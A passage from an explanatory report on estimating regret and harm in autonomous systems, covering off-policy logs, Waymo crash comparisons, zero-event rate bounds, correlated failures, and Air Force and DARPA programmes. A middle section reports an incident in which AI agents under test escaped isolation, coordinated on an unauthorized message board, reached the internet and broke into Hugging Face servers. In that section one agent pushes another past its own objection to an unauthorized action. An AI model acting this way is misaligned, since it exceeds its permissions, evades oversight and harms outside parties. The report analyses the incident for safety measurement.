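| Wind, north | 4,500 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind, south | 500 | 10 | 1/0.1 | 100 |

The drone did damage on 310 sorties and the comparator would have done so on about 150, so the estimated regret is 160. Two thirds of the comparator's total comes from ten damaging sorties, each counted as ten. The 95% interval for that total is about 86 to 214, so the interval for the regret is about 96 to 224.

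The estimate gets worse as the team tries the alternative less often. If the drone had flown south on only 1% of its windy sorties, the log would contain 50 such flights. At the same damage rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 did any damage, and the formula would then estimate zero damage for the southern route in wind. If the drone never flew south in wind, the formula always gives that estimate, and the comparator's total drops to 50 because the log has no such flights to count. An analyst can fill the gap with a model of the southern route, but the result is then only as accurate as the model.

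Many real logs can't be used to evaluate alternative actions because they contain no trials of them. LinUCB always takes the action with the highest score, and a hand-written safety rule always gives the same answer in the same situation. Hedge and EXP3 leave usable logs because they randomize. Human interventions cause a different problem. An operator may take over because they see smoke that the sensors missed. The log then shows more accidents after takeovers, and an analyst who doesn't know about the smoke will blame the operator.

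Matching the comparator is much harder for a team, because the comparator's choice is a joint action and every robot must match its part. If each of 20 robots has an independent one-in-two chance of doing what the comparator would have done, the whole team matches it about once in a million rounds. Policy regret raises the same difficulty over time, even for one robot. To follow the consequences of ten consecutive decisions at those odds, an analyst needs the robot to match the comparator all ten times, which happens once in 1,024 attempts.

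### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Driverless cars have an unusually full public record, and researchers mostly compare them with human drivers. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, summarizes its study of them in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, the study found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

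At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 200 crashes. If crashes are the loss and the average human driver is the comparator, the fleet's regret is 64 − 200 = −136. This is an interpretation, since the researchers compare crash rates and don't mention regret. Waymo's website gives a similar figure, the number of fewer crashes its cars had than benchmark drivers would have had over the same distance. That distance was 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026.

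The count of 64 is small enough for chance to matter. If crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is 49 to 82, so the true reduction could be between 59% and 75%. That range accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for any error in the benchmark. The overall figure also combines results that differ widely.

| Comparison in the IIHS study | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
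|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving no other vehicle | 85% lower |
| Running into the vehicle in front | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| All crashes, Phoenix | 76% lower |
| All crashes, Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| All crashes, San Francisco | 35% lower |
| All crashes, Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |

If a fleet moved most of its driving from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage could shrink without any change in the software. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the gap between cities may partly reflect differences in which crashes must be reported to the police.

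Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types, with benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Human Progress reports that intersection crashes causing an injury were 96% below the benchmark. The reductions were 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% each for crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. Sorting by type leaves fewer crashes in each group, which makes the estimates less precise. For example, if the benchmark is 20 crashes of one type and the fleet has 2, the reduction is 90%, but its 95% interval runs from about 64% to 99%.

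#### Who holds the data

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies don't. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a rival operator, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Even an independent study of Waymo's crash rate therefore relies on the company's own mileage figures.

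The crash counts also needed a lot of work, because people fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Companies, until a rule change in 2025, had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS summary, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading each incident description and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a deployed airbag as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene.

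Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads were classed as reportable under this test, so the result is sensitive to which crashes the researchers counted. If they had classed 50% more of Waymo's driverless crashes as reportable, the count would be 96 and the reduction would drop from 68% to 52%. The cars would still do better than human drivers by that measure. Teoh and colleagues warn that classifying crashes by hand cannot keep up as fleets grow.

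#### Which human?

The average human driver is an easy comparator to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a bar. Waymo's fleet had 64 crashes, so its regret would be −36 if a sober and attentive driver would have had 100 crashes over the same distance instead of 200, and +14 if such a driver would have had only 50.

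The human benchmark also averages over about 222 billion miles of all kinds of driving in those areas. If the taxis avoid certain roads or the worst weather, part of their advantage comes from easier conditions. The comparison also can't yet show whether the taxis have a lower death rate. A fleet that drove 50 million miles without a death could still have a long-run rate as high as 6 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, roughly five times the American average.

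### Counting harm alone

That last figure needs no comparator. Suppose each mission has an independent chance $p$ of an adverse event. The chance of $n$ missions without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 missions without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or three events in the next 10,000 missions. With one event in 10,000, the limit rises to about 0.047%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a team needs about 3 million missions without an event, which would take 300 years at 10,000 missions a year.

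A count of events measures adverse-action cost, which DARPA wanted CREATE to bound, but not regret. The limit on the event rate holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same, so a software update arguably means the count must start again. The limit also assumes that every event is logged. If operators detect only half of the events, 10,000 missions with no recorded events are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.06%.

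### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, which take actions by themselves, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Without any person telling them to, many of them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

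*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best public count of the agents involved. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Those who joined made up 58% of the agents on the board, but at most 3.5% of all those launched. To estimate a failure rate for the next deployment, an analyst has to decide which of these populations it will resemble.

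According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into one other outside service and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI states that its customers' data was not affected. This could be recorded in a log of adverse events as one incident, two outside victims, 41 servers or 700 misbehaving agents, so the calculated rate would differ by a factor of hundreds depending on the unit.

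Discovery was slow. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

An earlier sign came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of test, and the on-call responders advised staff that they did not need to stop it. A second alert followed on 5 July, after agents had taken over an internal service and overloaded it. Staff shut the service down and fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company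 missed or failed to act on. A count of only harm to outsiders would probably have been zero at the end of June, even though precursors to the breach had already occurred in OpenAI's own systems.

The numbers are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Some messages were missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

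Regret in this incident can be estimated fairly well against one comparator, an agent that gives up when it gets stuck. That agent would not have attacked anyone, so its harm is zero and regret in harm equals the total harm. No benefit offset that harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attacking did not improve the agents' scores, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Few cases are this simple, because giving up sometimes causes harm.

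OpenAI also argues that the conditions were unlike those in its products, where it says other safeguards would have flagged the behaviour. If so, the count cannot be applied directly to deployed agents, but it does show that a very large number of machines can fail together.

### Why copies of one model fail together

If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would typically join, and more than 25 almost never would. A figure of 700 means something linked their choices. OpenAI's account contains two kinds of link.

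One factor was a common cause. A single internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. In a summary of the joint investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a habit reinforced in training is present in every copy. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some runs in which agents probed systems they were supposed to leave alone. The agents also faced the same obstacle. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

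The other link is contagion. Agents passed each other credentials, discoveries and instructions, and did not reliably question goals that came from other agents. In one case, an agent paused because it recognized that an action was unauthorized, and another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Isolating agents from each other can reduce contagion, but it does not fix a flaw that every copy already has.

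A shared flaw can make machines fail together without changing the average number of failures. In the earlier example, each of 20 machines has a 1% chance of catastrophe on a mission, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 whether or not the failures are linked. If the machines fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18%, and all 20 essentially never fail at once. If a single flaw causes every failure, nothing goes wrong on 99% of missions, and the operator loses all 20 machines on the other 1%. Keeping spare machines protects against independent failures but not against a flaw that makes every machine fail at once.

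Linked failures also reduce what a clean record proves. Statisticians convert $n$ linked observations into an equivalent number of independent ones. If every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number, for the purpose of estimating an average rate, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. The same correction applies to the rule for missions without an event. Suppose 10,000 missions consisted of 500 outings by a group of 20 identical drones, and any flaw would affect the whole group at once. The operator then has 500 independent tests, so the highest plausible event rate is 0.6% instead of 0.03%.

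The bounds for Hedge and EXP3 still hold when failures are correlated, but most field estimates do not. Driverless taxis can also have correlated failures, since cars running the same software may all misread the same unfamiliar road sign. The interval of 59% to 75% for Waymo's advantage was calculated as if crashes were independent, and would be wider if one fault had caused several of them.

### The Air Force's study of unintended behaviour

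The US Air Force asked for a study of such failures at about the time DARPA launched CREATE. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board (2019), which advises the service on technology, set out the terms of reference for the study, *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, and scheduled it for 2020. The terms of reference cite failures in commercial systems, including airport luggage handling and self-driving cars.

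The document is mainly concerned with how many different conditions an adaptable machine can be in. With more inputs and more ways to adapt, the machine becomes a "near infinite state" system, and the range of its actual behaviour "can be unknowable". For example, forty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so 10,000 tests that each try one combination cover at most one in 100 million of them. The rule that 10,000 clean missions imply a rate below 0.03% therefore applies only to the mix of situations those missions sampled. An enemy can deliberately create a different mix, and the terms of reference also mention this danger, citing false input data and attacks on the decision process.

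The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board was to collect past cases, classify the unintended behaviours and trace them to their origins in software, surroundings and use. It was also to look for protections beyond "simple run-time limiters", meaning rules that stop a machine when it crosses a fixed boundary. DARPA had also objected to relying on hard-coded safeguards alone. A briefing was scheduled for July 2020 and a published report for that December. In February 2020 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, prepared Wojton and Porter's *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2020) as a contribution on testing.

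The terms of reference cover how to make unintended behaviour less likely and easier to detect, and call for methods that can put probabilities on software errors. They do not mention regret or a limit on total harm. Estimating the expected harm would require both those probabilities and the amount of harm each error does.

### What DARPA's DICE programme will measure

DARPA's call for DICE proposals, posted in June 2026, comes closer to setting numerical targets. The 36-month programme is to test collectives of AI agents in simulation. Its main measures are the complexity of the missions a collective can complete, the number of messages it needs to recover from a disruption, and the number of steps over which an agent stays coherent in its role.

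| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a mission | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages to recover, for $n$ agents | order $n^2$ | order $n \log n$ | order $n$ |
| Steps an agent stays in role | Multiple, without attack | 1,000, under attack | 10,000, under attack |

The recovery target is strict, allowing each agent about 500 messages in the first phase, 12 in the second and one in the third, ignoring constants. A team that meets it could reorganize over a poor radio link. But the target only limits the number of messages, so a team that recovers quickly scores the same whether it hit a school or lost a sensor.

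Coherence is harder to define. One of the measures the call proposes splits an agent's error into a systematic part, the bias, and a variable part, the variance, and takes the ratio

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A low ratio means an agent is coherent, though not necessarily accurate. Suppose one drone always drops its load at the same spot, 10 metres from the target. Its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0, so its ratio is 0, the best possible. Another drone is off by 1 metre on average, with a variance of 4. Its total error is 5, a twentieth of the first drone's, but its ratio is 0.8. Consistency helps team-mates plan around an agent, but it does little to prevent harm, and if every agent in the collective has the same bias, they will all make the same error. The call also asks for separate measures of whether agents stay aligned with the mission, which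 should catch some of these cases.

CREATE set out to limit the cost of unintended actions. DICE, the newer programme, has no main measure of that cost or of regret. It addresses conditions that can lead to harm, such as agents drifting from their roles or pursuing their own goals. The July incident suggests that this is worth doing, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had drifted far from their assigned tasks. Others were still looking for a way to pass their own test, so a check for role drift might have missed them.

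DICE's designers also plan to use agents built on different models, which should make identical failures less likely. But according to the call, the best models represent common concepts in very similar ways, so the mistakes of models from different suppliers may not be independent. To test resilience, the evaluators will instruct some agents to behave as if they had failed or turned against the mission. The call also includes a request for scenarios in which collusion can emerge without instructions.

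Regret would be easier to measure in DICE than in the field. In the first phase, the evaluators will compare each decentralized collective with a centrally directed one on the same kind of mission. If they scored unintended harm in both, the difference in harm would be a regret. The call invites the evaluators to propose further measures, so they could still add this score. In the later phases, collectives will compete against each other, so the evaluators would need to measure policy regret. The notional start date is February 2027, which would put the first comparison in September 2027.
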